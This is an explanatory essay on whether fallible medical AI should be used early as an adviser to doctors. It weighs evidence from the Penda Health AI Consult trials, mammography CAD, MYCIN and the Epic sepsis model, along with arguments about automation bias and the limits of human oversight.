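# Should medical AI be used early on as an adviser to doctors?

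## What an advisory medical AI is and what counts as early

Advisory medical AI is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, risk score, warning or treatment suggestion that the clinician may reject. Such software, known as clinical decision support, has existed since the 1970s. Older programs mostly followed rules written by people, while many current ones use models that learn from data. Developers often release these newer programs while they still make frequent mistakes, arguing that the software only advises and a doctor decides. Doctors and researchers disagree about whether this is a good enough reason.

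A consultation at a clinic in Nairobi shows how the arrangement works. A mother said her 17-month-old child had had watery diarrhoea since the morning. The clinician found no dehydration, and the laboratory found no parasites in the stool. The clinician diagnosed gastroenteritis and prescribed rehydration salts, zinc and metronidazole, an antibiotic that also kills some parasites. A red alert then appeared on the screen, recommending that the metronidazole be stopped because it should not be used for uncomplicated gastroenteritis without a protozoal infection. The clinician removed the drug and kept the rest of the plan.

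The case comes from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study that OpenAI funded and helped to analyse. The alert came from AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics, built into its electronic medical record. AI Consult sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and answers in free text. Most of the people who treat patients at Penda are clinical officers, who are not physicians and have completed three years of training and a supervised year. The word "clinician" covers clinical officers, nurses and doctors.

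AI Consult counts as advisory because the clinician could have kept the metronidazole. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, but acknowledging it doesn't change the prescription. A yellow alert is a bell that the clinician can open or ignore, and green is a tick. Clinicians still faced pressure, because during the 2025 rollout Penda's managers counted how many visits each clinician left "in red" and sent each of them their own figure and how it compared with their colleagues'.

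### Four forms of advice

Advisory tools differ in who starts the exchange and in how easily the clinician can verify what comes back.

An AI second reader of images runs without a doctor having to ask. In breast screening, for instance, the software routinely examines each mammogram and flags suspicious findings. The radiologist can check a finding fairly easily by looking at the same spot on the same image, but a biopsy is needed to settle whether a shadow is cancer.

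Risk alerts also appear without the clinician asking for them. The software calculates from the patient's record how likely a condition is, and interrupts when the score passes a threshold. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a common target. The clinician has much less to check, because the score condenses many measurements into one number and may concern something that no examination can yet reveal. A patient who looks well therefore does not prove the score wrong. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, that a clinician at the bedside can recognise when a score plainly contradicts the patient's condition. The review also describes how a model's slow decline across thousands of patients can go unnoticed by everyone who uses it, as happened with one sepsis model.

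The 2025 version of AI Consult checks the clinician's notes in the background. It runs whenever the clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on, and it returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. The reason makes an alert much easier to verify. In the diarrhoea case, the clinician could compare it with a stool report in the same record. Other alerts are harder to verify immediately. Michigan Public (2026) reported that AI Consult prompted a clinical officer to refer a Nairobi child with a suspected heart condition, which a specialist then had to confirm. The check also covers only what someone has typed. Korom and colleagues describe safety incidents in which the relevant detail never entered the record, so no alert could have helped.

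With a chatbot, the clinician starts the exchange. Penda's first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, was close to this form. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that the clinician pressed a button and chose one of four ready-made prompts. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits, which is one reason Penda rebuilt it to run automatically. A more basic limit is that a clinician who does not suspect a mistake has little reason to ask about it. Chatbot advice also takes the most work to verify, because a fluent answer may combine a correct diagnosis with a wrong dose, and the clinician has to look up each claim separately. A clinician who asked because she did not know the answer is also poorly placed to judge it.

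In autonomous use, the software's output takes effect without a clinician approving each case. Sánchez cites a system that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease of the retina. In a trial of 900 people, it gave its results without a specialist rereading the images. The line between autonomous and advisory use is less clear than the definitions suggest. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported mammography, radiologists remained in charge of the reading, but the software replaced the second human reader for many women. This cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% compared with the standard practice of two human readers.

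### Errors of reliance and measures of accuracy

Clinicians can trust an AI adviser too little to benefit from it, or so much that they follow its mistakes. Over-reliance, or automation bias, means accepting wrong automated advice when one's own judgment or the available evidence would have led to the right answer. For example, a doctor over-relies on the software if she correctly suspects meningitis but drops the idea because the software suggests influenza.

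Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where the clinician acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because the tool gave no warning. One Penda clinician complained of red alerts against injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. Following such an alert and prescribing tablets, which the patient would have vomited up, would have been a commission error. Korom and colleagues report that a pregnant patient received a drug unsuitable for the first trimester and that AI Consult did not suggest a safer one. This was an omission error if the clinician took the lack of a warning as clearance. But the clinician might have prescribed the drug anyway, which would make it an ordinary mistake that the tool failed to prevent, and the record of a single case can rarely show which happened.

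Under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring correct automated advice, seems to have been common at Penda. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of AI Consult with GPT-4o between April and July 2025 and had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 716. So few alerts were bad, and so few were followed fully, that in most of those 716 cases the clinician must have set aside sound advice at least in part.

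Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, according to Sánchez, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard reading, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AI-supported screening therefore found about 80 of every 100 women with breast cancer and gave a false alarm to about 15 of every 1,000 women without breast cancer. The AI-supported figures describe radiologists and software working together and would not necessarily hold for the software alone.

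Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true. Among the first 80,033 women in MASAI, radiologists with AI support recalled about 22 in every 1,000 for further tests and found cancer in about 6, which gives a positive predictive value of roughly 28%. This measure depends on how common the disease is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

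The retinopathy system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. If 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags about 174 of them and 74 healthy people, so 70% of its alarms are true. If only 20 of the 1,000 have the disease, the same system flags about 17 of them and 91 healthy people, and 16% of its alarms are true.

Frequent false alarms lead to alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings. Penda ran into this problem while testing AI Consult, which showed red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that a busy clinic could not realistically fill. Penda's staff made the threshold more lenient. Such a change usually reduces interruptions but also removes some correct warnings.

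### Three meanings of "early"

People call a medical tool early for reasons that have little to do with one another.

They may mean that the model still makes many errors. AI Consult was early in this sense in 2025. Korom and colleagues had independent physicians rate a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Where AI Consult's last response on the diagnosis was green, the physicians still found a meaningful diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits. Where it was red, they found one in 46.2%, so more than half of the diagnoses that ended in red passed their scrutiny. Pairs of physicians agreed with each other only somewhat better than chance would predict, and the percentages are rough for that reason. They are still a long way from what one expects of a finished instrument. (The experts in the later trial judged something else, namely whether the advice in an alert was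 safe and appropriate, which explains how their verdict could be so much kinder.)

They may instead mean that the model has been shown to work elsewhere but is new to this hospital. A hospital in Quito that bought the mammography software from the Swedish trial would have good evidence for the product but none about how it performs with the hospital's own machines, patients and radiologists. Sánchez found no studies from Latin America that met his criteria, although health systems there usually import such tools without a local clinical evaluation. At Penda, where the problem was milder, clinicians asked for closer agreement with Kenyan guidelines and for suggestions limited to drugs they could obtain. A hospital can look for such mismatches with a silent trial, in which the tool runs on live patient data but the treating clinicians don't see its output. Penda ran its tool this way, in "shadow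 mode", for the clinicians in its comparison group.

Or they may mean that data from use are still changing the tool. In the first month of the 2025 rollout, Penda revised AI Consult's prompts and alert thresholds in response to clinicians' feedback, so the tool used in April was not strictly the same as the one used in February. Clinicians gave a thumbs-down to about 13% of the responses they rated in the first two weeks and to between 4% and 7% afterwards. Penda did not retrain the underlying model, GPT-4o. With an adaptive model, data from use change the model itself, whereas a locked model stays fixed after release.

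A tool can be early in one of these senses and mature in another. The sepsis model that Sánchez discusses was an established product in clinical use, but when outside researchers tested it, its area under the curve was 0.63. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The product was therefore still early in its accuracy, even though hospitals already used it. The mammography software in the imagined Quito hospital is the reverse case, because good evidence shows that it is accurate but it hasn't been tried there.

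Whether a tool counts as early can also change as soon as its model is replaced. Penda designed AI Consult so that another model could replace GPT-4o, and OpenAI had already released stronger ones by the time Korom and colleagues published. A replacement might well make fewer errors, but it would be new to Penda's clinics, and the earlier results would no longer apply to it exactly.

### How many doctors use AI, and for what

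The most recent detailed US figures on physicians' use of AI come from the American Medical Association (AMA). Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026, of whom 1,342 answered the question about use. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, says that 81% "use AI in their practices". That figure is the sum of the 72% who named at least one use and the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The other 19% reported no use. The release compares the 81% with 38% in 2023, when the survey did not yet offer the "unsure" answer. It is fairer to compare 72% with 38%, which still means that use nearly doubled.

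Most of this use is not advice about a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| Use (physicians could name several) | 2024 | 2026 | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% | Reference, at times advice |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% | Mainly clerical |
| Billing codes, charts, visit notes | 21% | 28% | Clerical |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% | Clerical |
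| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% | Mainly clerical |
| Translation | 14% | 18% | Communication |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% | Clinical advice |

About one physician in six reports using AI for help with diagnosis, the clearest case of clinical advice on the list. Research summaries are harder to classify. A doctor who reads up on a disease in the evening is using a reference work, but one who asks for the standard treatment with the patient in the next room is taking advice, and the survey does not separate the two. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports an estimate by OpenEvidence, a company whose tool answers medical questions, that 40% of US doctors use the tool daily. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which 39% mention research summaries from any tool at any frequency. The AMA's figures are also uncertain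 because they rely on physicians' own reports, which were not checked against what their practices had installed.

### The three positions

Supporters of early advisory use argue that clinicians will stop most of the bad advice and that patients should have the good advice now. Penda's leaders reasoned roughly this way when they extended AI Consult after an audit of 100 cases found no unsafe output. Those who would wait answer that an accurate model does not guarantee that clinicians will make better decisions with it, so a tool should stay out of routine care until studies of clinicians and patients show a benefit. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) describes a newer position, which Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors took in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 and which the AMA rejects. Emanuel's group argues that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at many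 cognitive tasks, or soon will, so keeping a doctor in the loop may make the results worse.

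## The case for early use as advice to doctors

Supporters of early use usually concede that the tools make mistakes. They argue that a fallible tool can still improve care when a clinician stands between it and the patient. The argument has four premises:

1. Care without the tool already contains many errors. (Empirical.)
2. A tool that is sometimes wrong can still correct some of those errors. (Empirical.)
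3. The clinician can reject the tool's bad advice. (Empirical, if "can" means that she is able to recognise it.)
4. The right comparison is with the care patients would get without the tool, and a perfect tool is the wrong yardstick. (A judgement about standards, which no experiment could settle.)

Supporters conclude that clinicians should have the tool now, because every month of delay leaves patients with errors that it would have prevented.

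A case in OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) shows how a fallible tool can catch a mistake. A Penda clinician diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood count, already in the record, showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells. Those results point to anaemia, which the clinician had not listed. AI Consult flagged the omission, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses. Spotting the anaemia took no great medical skill, but a clinician thinking about a sore throat can easily overlook it.

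A tool can help in this way even if it is a worse diagnostician than the clinician it advises, provided the two make different mistakes. Suppose the clinician gets 20 of 100 diagnoses wrong, the tool gets 30 wrong, and both are wrong about the same 10 patients. The tool is then right about the other 10 patients the clinician misdiagnoses. Her errors would fall from 20 to 10 if she could always tell which of them was right, but would rise to 30 if she always deferred to the tool.

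The argument therefore depends heavily on clinicians' ability to reject bad advice. Clinicians at Penda were free to reject it, but whether clinicians recognise it is a separate question. Supporters tend not to state that their conclusion holds only if clinicians recognise bad advice often enough for the tool's corrections to outweigh the mistakes it introduces.

### How many errors there are without the tool

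In the best-known US study of harm from diagnostic error, *Burden of Serious Harms from Diagnostic Error in the USA* (2023), Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables about 795,000 Americans each year, with a plausible range from 598,000 to just over a million. They multiplied the number of new cases of major diseases by published rates of missed diagnosis and of serious harm after a miss, then extrapolated to all diseases. The range is wide partly because some of those rates are based on few studies.

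Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, uses a similar number in his 2026 book on AI in health care. *A Giant Leap*, Publishers Weekly's review of the book, quotes him as writing that medical mistakes severely harm or kill nearly one million Americans a year. That figure covers mistakes of every kind, including many that no diagnostic adviser could prevent. Yet it is only a little higher than an estimate for misdiagnosis alone, which suggests that both are rough. Ezekiel Emanuel, who wants to go well beyond advisory use, says in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) that the rate of misdiagnosis is high but that nobody knows exactly how high.

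OpenAI's figures for Penda allow a rough estimate of error rates in primary care in Nairobi. From a 16% reduction in diagnostic errors, OpenAI calculates that AI Consult would prevent such errors in 22,000 visits a year. Without the tool, then, about 137,000 of Penda's nearly half a million annual visits, more than a quarter, would contain a diagnostic error. By the same calculation, more than two visits out of five would contain a treatment error. Most of these errors probably did little damage, since only 4.3% of patients treated without the tool told Penda's staff eight days later that they were not feeling better.

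The evidence for the first premise is therefore good, though nobody can put a reliable number on it. The evidence doesn't show how many of the errors an adviser could help prevent.

### Where doctors are scarce

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people. Most rich countries have around ten times as many per person. Supporters of early use often give this shortage as the reason not to wait, because many patients there are treated by clinicians who would have nobody to ask without an AI adviser, even an imperfect one.

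Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, describes that situation in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. Her team may treat five or six patients an hour, with widely varying complaints and often no specialist to call on. She finds AI Consult's recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. According to NPR, the tool cost 4 cents per patient in the 2025 trial, far less than any specialist's opinion. In *Is AI the Cure for Health Care's Biggest Challenges?*, Wachter tells Ford that where specialists are scarce, AI could let a nurse practitioner give care that has traditionally required a doctor, or give a general practitioner access to a specialist's knowledge.

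Good advice is more valuable where clinicians are scarce, but clinicians there are also less able to catch bad advice. A clinician with ten or twelve minutes for each patient has little time to check a recommendation. One without specialist training may not know that it is wrong, and has no colleague to ask. The third premise is therefore least secure in these settings, even though the first is most pressing there.

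An adviser does not by itself shorten the queue, either, because the same clinicians still see the same patients, though perhaps a little better. The Penda trial did not examine access to care. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved in the trial, told NPR that he saw the greatest promise in improving access, for instance if AI drafted the notes and left clinicians time for more patients.

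### Comparing the tool with ordinary care

Wachter writes in his book that "AI doesn’t have to be perfect to be better". He defended the idea at a public talk in June 2026, summarised in the Computer History Museum's *A Giant Leap* (2026). He said that driverless cars attract intense scrutiny whenever they make a mistake, though they may be safer overall than human drivers. He wants people to judge medical AI by a similar comparison, against a health system with long waits, exhausted clinicians and preventable errors.

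This standard is hard to fault. A hospital that rejects a tool because it makes mistakes, without asking how many mistakes its doctors make, may be choosing the more dangerous option. But the standard is harder to apply in medicine than in driving. Analysts can count crashes per mile for both software and human drivers. Medicine has no such count for misdiagnosis, so anyone who uses ordinary care as the benchmark needs to measure how often it goes wrong. Emanuel told Southwick that researchers need such a count to make this comparison.

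Care could also improve without the tool, since a clinic could spend the same money and staff time on something else. OpenAI itself says AI Consult's effects are similar in size to those of programmes that curb unnecessary antibiotics and alerts that remind doctors to prescribe statins, though it adds that one AI system covers a much wider range of decisions.

### What only real work reveals

Supporters also argue that early use helps developers improve the tool. Some faults show up only when clinicians use the software in a working clinic, so developers cannot adapt it to clinical work if they keep it in the laboratory.

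The history of MYCIN gives this some support. Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues built the program at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious bacterial infections. It applied several hundred if-then rules that its builders had drawn from specialists, each with a number for the strength of the evidence. For example, if an organism stained gram-positive, was round and grew in chains, it was probably a streptococcus, with a certainty of 0.7 on a scale that ran up to 1. MYCIN worked backwards from the question of which organisms needed treatment, asking the doctor for the facts its rules required about the patient and the laboratory cultures. The doctor typed in the answers, and the program proposed antibiotics with doses.

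In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu and colleagues (1979) tested MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis. Nine people, including five specialists from the Stanford faculty, prescribed for the same cases, and eight experts rated all the prescriptions without knowing which were the program's. The experts judged MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five faculty specialists. Because MYCIN worked alone on written cases, the study could not show whether a doctor would prescribe better with its advice.

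Although MYCIN matched the specialists on paper, it never entered routine use. It had no connection to hospital records, so a session could take half an hour of typing at a terminal, and nobody had settled who would be responsible if its advice harmed a patient.

OpenAI calls a modern version of this problem the "model-implementation gap", the distance between what models can do and how people use them in practice. Its evidence comes from the first month of AI Consult's 2025 rollout, when the tool sometimes failed to run when it should have, a fault that testing could not reveal. It also raised alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, although Penda does not routinely take them. Clinicians often ignored red alerts because they did not realise how important these were. After colleagues and managers coached them, the share of visits they left with an unresolved red alert fell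 from 35–40% to 20%.

Some of these faults could have been found without live use. A silent trial would have exposed the blood pressure alerts, if someone had read the hidden output. It could not have shown that clinicians would ignore red alerts, because they don't see any alerts in a silent trial. The argument for learning through early use is strongest for faults like this, which lie in how people respond to the tool. A few clinics may be enough to find many of them.

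Finding rare faults takes more cases. Penda's early audit found nothing harmful in 100 outputs, but a tool that gave harmful advice in 3% of cases would still pass such an audit about one time in twenty. If that tool advised on every Penda visit, it would give harmful advice up to 15,000 times a year. Wider use makes developers more likely to notice such a fault, but the first patients bear the risk in the meantime.

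OpenAI has an obvious interest in claiming that the main problem now lies in implementation. It sells access to its models, funded the study, advised on the tool's development, and has staff among the authors. Its claim that model performance is "no longer the limiting factor" is doubtful for GPT-4o, given how often the reviewing physicians found errors in diagnoses that AI Consult had marked green. Models have improved rapidly since then, as OpenAI points out, but the study did not test the newer ones at Penda.

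### The comparison with a trainee

First-year doctors make more mistakes than senior doctors, but hospitals let them treat patients because a senior doctor reviews their work and they need the practice to become competent. One could think of an advisory tool in the same way. Owens reports that in August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper on assessing medical devices that use generative AI much as one would assess a physician.

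The comparison holds in part, because a hospital can limit what the tool may do, have someone review its output, and widen its role as its record improves. In a GeriPal podcast interview about his book, Wachter similarly favoured starting with relatively low-risk tools, such as those that write up visits or summarise charts.

The comparison fails when it comes to the spread of errors. A trainee who has learned the wrong dose of a drug endangers the patients on her ward until someone corrects her, and the trainee at the next hospital probably has a different gap in her knowledge. If 500 clinics use one model with the same flaw, patients in all 500 are exposed to it. Each clinic sees only a few of the cases, so each may take them for isolated slips. (A correction can reach all 500 at once too, which no medical school can manage.)

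A supervisor also cannot question the tool as she would a trainee. When a junior doctor proposes an odd treatment, her senior asks why, and the answer usually reveals whether she has misread a result or misunderstood the disease. MYCIN allowed something similar, since a doctor could ask why it needed a piece of information and see the rule it was applying. An LLM will also give a reason on request, but that reason is newly generated text and may not reflect what led to the original advice. Trainees are also more predictable. A trainee who handles difficult cases well can normally be trusted with simple ones, but Wachter told Ford that he had seen ChatGPT give both spectacular answers and bizarre, potentially dangerous ones.

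Supervision also assumes that the supervisor knows more, but many clinicians use these tools because they expect better answers from them than they could give themselves. Njeri told NPR that AI Consult was like "having a superior". Wachter uses OpenEvidence on the wards for questions he used to take to specialists, though he says he would not accept its diagnosis without checking. The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, would rather people did not compare AI to humans at all. In its 2024 policy, which Centor, Daneshvar and Pandita (2024) present in *Annals On Call*, the college argues that such comparisons can lead people to trust and rely on software too much.

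### Support for advice and support for early release

The main US physicians' organisations endorse AI in an advisory role. The AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which its *Artificial intelligence vs. augmented intelligence* defines as AI designed to enhance human intelligence rather than replace it. In a fuller account published in August 2026, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, the AMA expects many of doctors' tasks to change and accepts that some could pass to other staff, patients or software. It reserves five lasting responsibilities for physicians: keeping patients' trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the use of technology, and preparing the next generation of doctors. The AMA represents physicians, so its confidence that their role will last is unsurprising.

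That list gives hospitals no standard for how good a tool must be before doctors start taking its advice. When the AMA does address timing, it leans towards requiring evidence first. According to its *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, its policy since 2018 has been to promote "clinically validated" AI, with oversight that depends on the risk of harm and the level of automation. In an article about a Utah pilot of autonomous prescribing, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, wrote that physicians must be able to trust that such systems have passed rigorous evaluation before they enter patient care (quoted in Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). He has also acknowledged the downside of delay. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI is ‘happening now’*, he asked in December 2025 whether one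 should regulate before trying or try first, and warned that too much regulation would reduce action while too little could harm patients.

The ACP is more explicit. Its first recommendation in 2024 was that AI should complement clinicians' reasoning and decisions, not supplant them. It recognised that excessive scepticism may cause patients to miss a benefit. But Centor and colleagues also restate the college's view, held since the 1980s, that new technologies should prove safe and effective before they become common practice, and they recommend randomised trials in real-world settings. This position accepts much of the argument from learning but rejects the idea that a doctor's supervision can substitute for proof. The college's August 2026 ethics paper keeps AI in a supportive role in which it should "respect and promote" a physician's independent judgment, as quoted in RheumNow's *ACP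 Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026).

Wachter comes closest to defending early use. Although he calls the tools immature, he thinks that, for now, doctors who use AI will give better care than either doctors or AI alone. He told Ford that a doctor in the loop is essential to patients' safety for the foreseeable future. He told Smith that waiting ten years for scribes and chart summaries would be a mistake when the need is so great. But those are among the least risky uses, and he places help with diagnosis and treatment later. He also doesn't expect doctors to stay in the loop permanently in every field. He predicts that within about ten years AI will read most X-rays and scans without a radiologist and refer perhaps one in ten to one.

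## The case for waiting until benefit is shown

Those who would wait first argue that AI can be called "advisory" however much it shapes a doctor's decision, as long as the doctor signs it. A doctor who prescribes whatever the software suggests formally has the final say, as does a doctor who ignores it.

Critics of early release also argue that people are poor at watching for rare errors, so a clinician's signature protects patients less than it seems to. They add that once a hospital has bought a tool and built it into its routines, it seldom removes the tool, even after disappointing results. If both claims hold, the best time to find out whether a tool helps is before clinicians depend on it, and developers should have to show a benefit before release.

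*The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on software that writes up consultations, argues that a clinician's signature doesn't guarantee effective checking, even with a tool that most people consider low-risk. Clinicians who approve such notes may have to answer for text they did not write, and a symptom missing from a fluent note is hard to spot. The same problem arises with a list of possible diagnoses that omits the right one.

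### Watching for rare errors

In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warn against relying heavily on clinicians' vigilance to keep AI safe, because people err and their attention is unreliable. They propose ways of designing systems to support that attention. Wachter, a physician, also calls a doctor in the loop essential for now. This is compatible with the warning, because a doctor's oversight can be necessary without being enough on its own.

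The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes one reason clinicians may miss a model's mistakes, known as vigilance decrement. If the model is rarely wrong, they may gradually stop looking for mistakes.

Suppose a tool gives wrong advice about 100 of every 1,000 patients, and clinicians, who meet its errors often, catch 60 of them. Forty errors get through. Its successor is wrong about only 20 patients in 1,000, but clinicians have come to trust it and catch just 2. Eighteen errors get through. Patients are safer with the second tool, but almost all of the improvement comes from the model and hardly any from the person checking it. A hospital that adopted the second tool "because a doctor reviews everything" would be relying on the wrong safeguard. It would need to know how accurate the model is, which somebody has to measure. (The numbers are invented. Experiments on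 how many errors clinicians really catch come later.)

Workload makes checking harder still. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before acting on it, although many clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises the work of the legal scholar Nicholson Price, who thinks that rushed care leaves little room for careful oversight, especially in poorly funded settings.

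The vigilance a tool requires depends partly on its design. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, an interview study, describes concern about having to cross-check every area that software highlights on a chest X-ray. Participants preferred AI that checked people's work for errors. AI Consult is closer to this, because the clinician records a diagnosis before the alert appears. The vigilance argument is therefore stronger against tools that give their advice first.

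### When human review becomes a reason to release

A promise of human review can also make people less careful about what they release. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, surveys 41 policy documents on public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the research supports none of these safeguards. People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases, explanations can increase their trust in bad recommendations, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

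Green's second criticism is that such policies create a false sense of security. Officials adopt an algorithm they would not trust on its own because a person will review its output. His clearest example is a Wisconsin Supreme Court case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court let judges consider the score as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, so it has to be good enough to justify those changes.

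An AI adviser can help only by changing what clinicians do, but clinicians who are open to its advice can also be persuaded when it is wrong.

Green would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use an algorithm. An agency would have to show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. The experiments would start with laypeople in a laboratory and move on to practitioners. The agency would then publish its justification, get public approval, and monitor the algorithm in use. Green would bar an algorithm altogether if it is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of individual judgement. That would probably rule out an error-prone diagnostic tool.

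Green's evidence comes largely from courts, policing and laboratory experiments, and it may not carry over fully to medicine. A doctor who doubts a recommendation can often order another test, while a judge who doubts a risk score has no equivalent. Green also cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The research therefore supports his more modest demand that someone test the oversight before relying on it, but it doesn't prove that oversight must fail in a clinic.

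### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Three medical tools that hospitals adopted early show what can go wrong. In each case, the damage could have come from a weak model, a lack of testing where clinicians would use it, payment for use regardless of results, or over-reliance.

In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography, an early second reader that marked suspicious areas on the image. Supporters hoped it would help radiologists notice cancers they would otherwise miss.

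Much of the early support came from laboratory tests on selected images. In a typical example from 2003, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women. For 31 of the women, the original screening had found nothing but a cancer had appeared before the next one. With CAD, the radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of their readings of those 31 cases, up from 32.2% without it. They also wanted to recall 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%. Extra false alarms matter far more in ordinary screening than in this test, because a quarter of the women in the test had cancer, whereas radiologists find only four or five cancers per 1,000 women in ordinary screening.

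In 2001, fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms involved CAD. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, increased its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of mammograms, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

In 2007 Joshua Fenton and his colleagues published a study of 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. At the seven facilities that adopted computer-aided detection (CAD), specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Radiologists there found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before adopting CAD and 4.20 after. Sensitivity appeared to rise from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women with cancer had been screened with CAD, so the difference could easily have been chance. A larger follow-up in 2011, summarised in NEJM Clinician, covered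 1.6 million mammograms and found a smaller drop in specificity, from 91.9% to 91.4%, and no change in sensitivity.

Constance Lehman's group then compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists had read with CAD and 129,807 that they had read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* reported in 2015 that CAD did not improve accuracy on any measure or in any subgroup of women. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Lehman called CAD "a story of getting ahead of ourselves" in *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

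Both studies were observational, and clinics may have used CAD more often for difficult images. In a randomised trial of 31,057 women, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), one reader with CAD performed about as well as two readers. That result mattered in countries where two radiologists read every mammogram, but the trial did not compare one reader with and without CAD, which is the comparison an American clinic with one reader would need when deciding whether to buy the software.

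Payment explains how widely CAD spread, but not its disappointing results. Most of the mammograms in Fenton's study were taken before Medicare raised its payment, and accuracy had already fallen at the facilities using CAD. The main problem was that the model raised far too many false alarms. Radiologists had to consider nearly 2,000 false marks for every one that pointed to a cancer.

Over-reliance on CAD may have led radiologists to miss more cancers. Among 107 radiologists in Lehman's study who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman's group urged caution about this comparison because it covered only a subgroup. An earlier laboratory study found that radiologists were less likely to act on some visible lesions if CAD had left them unmarked, which would be an omission error. Newer AI software has since done better in trials such as MASAI,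 so CAD's failure does not mean that all second-reader software will fail.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had tested the model before release, but outside researchers later found that it performed considerably worse than in Epic's tests.

The best known of these outside tests was published by Andrew Wong and colleagues in 2021. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, they found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, along with the area under the curve of 0.63 mentioned earlier. If 70 of 1,000 hospital patients developed sepsis, a model with those figures would raise alerts for about 190 patients. About 23 of them would have sepsis, and the model would miss the other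 47 patients who developed it.

Results for sepsis prediction differed widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the area under the curve in external tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, which is quite good.

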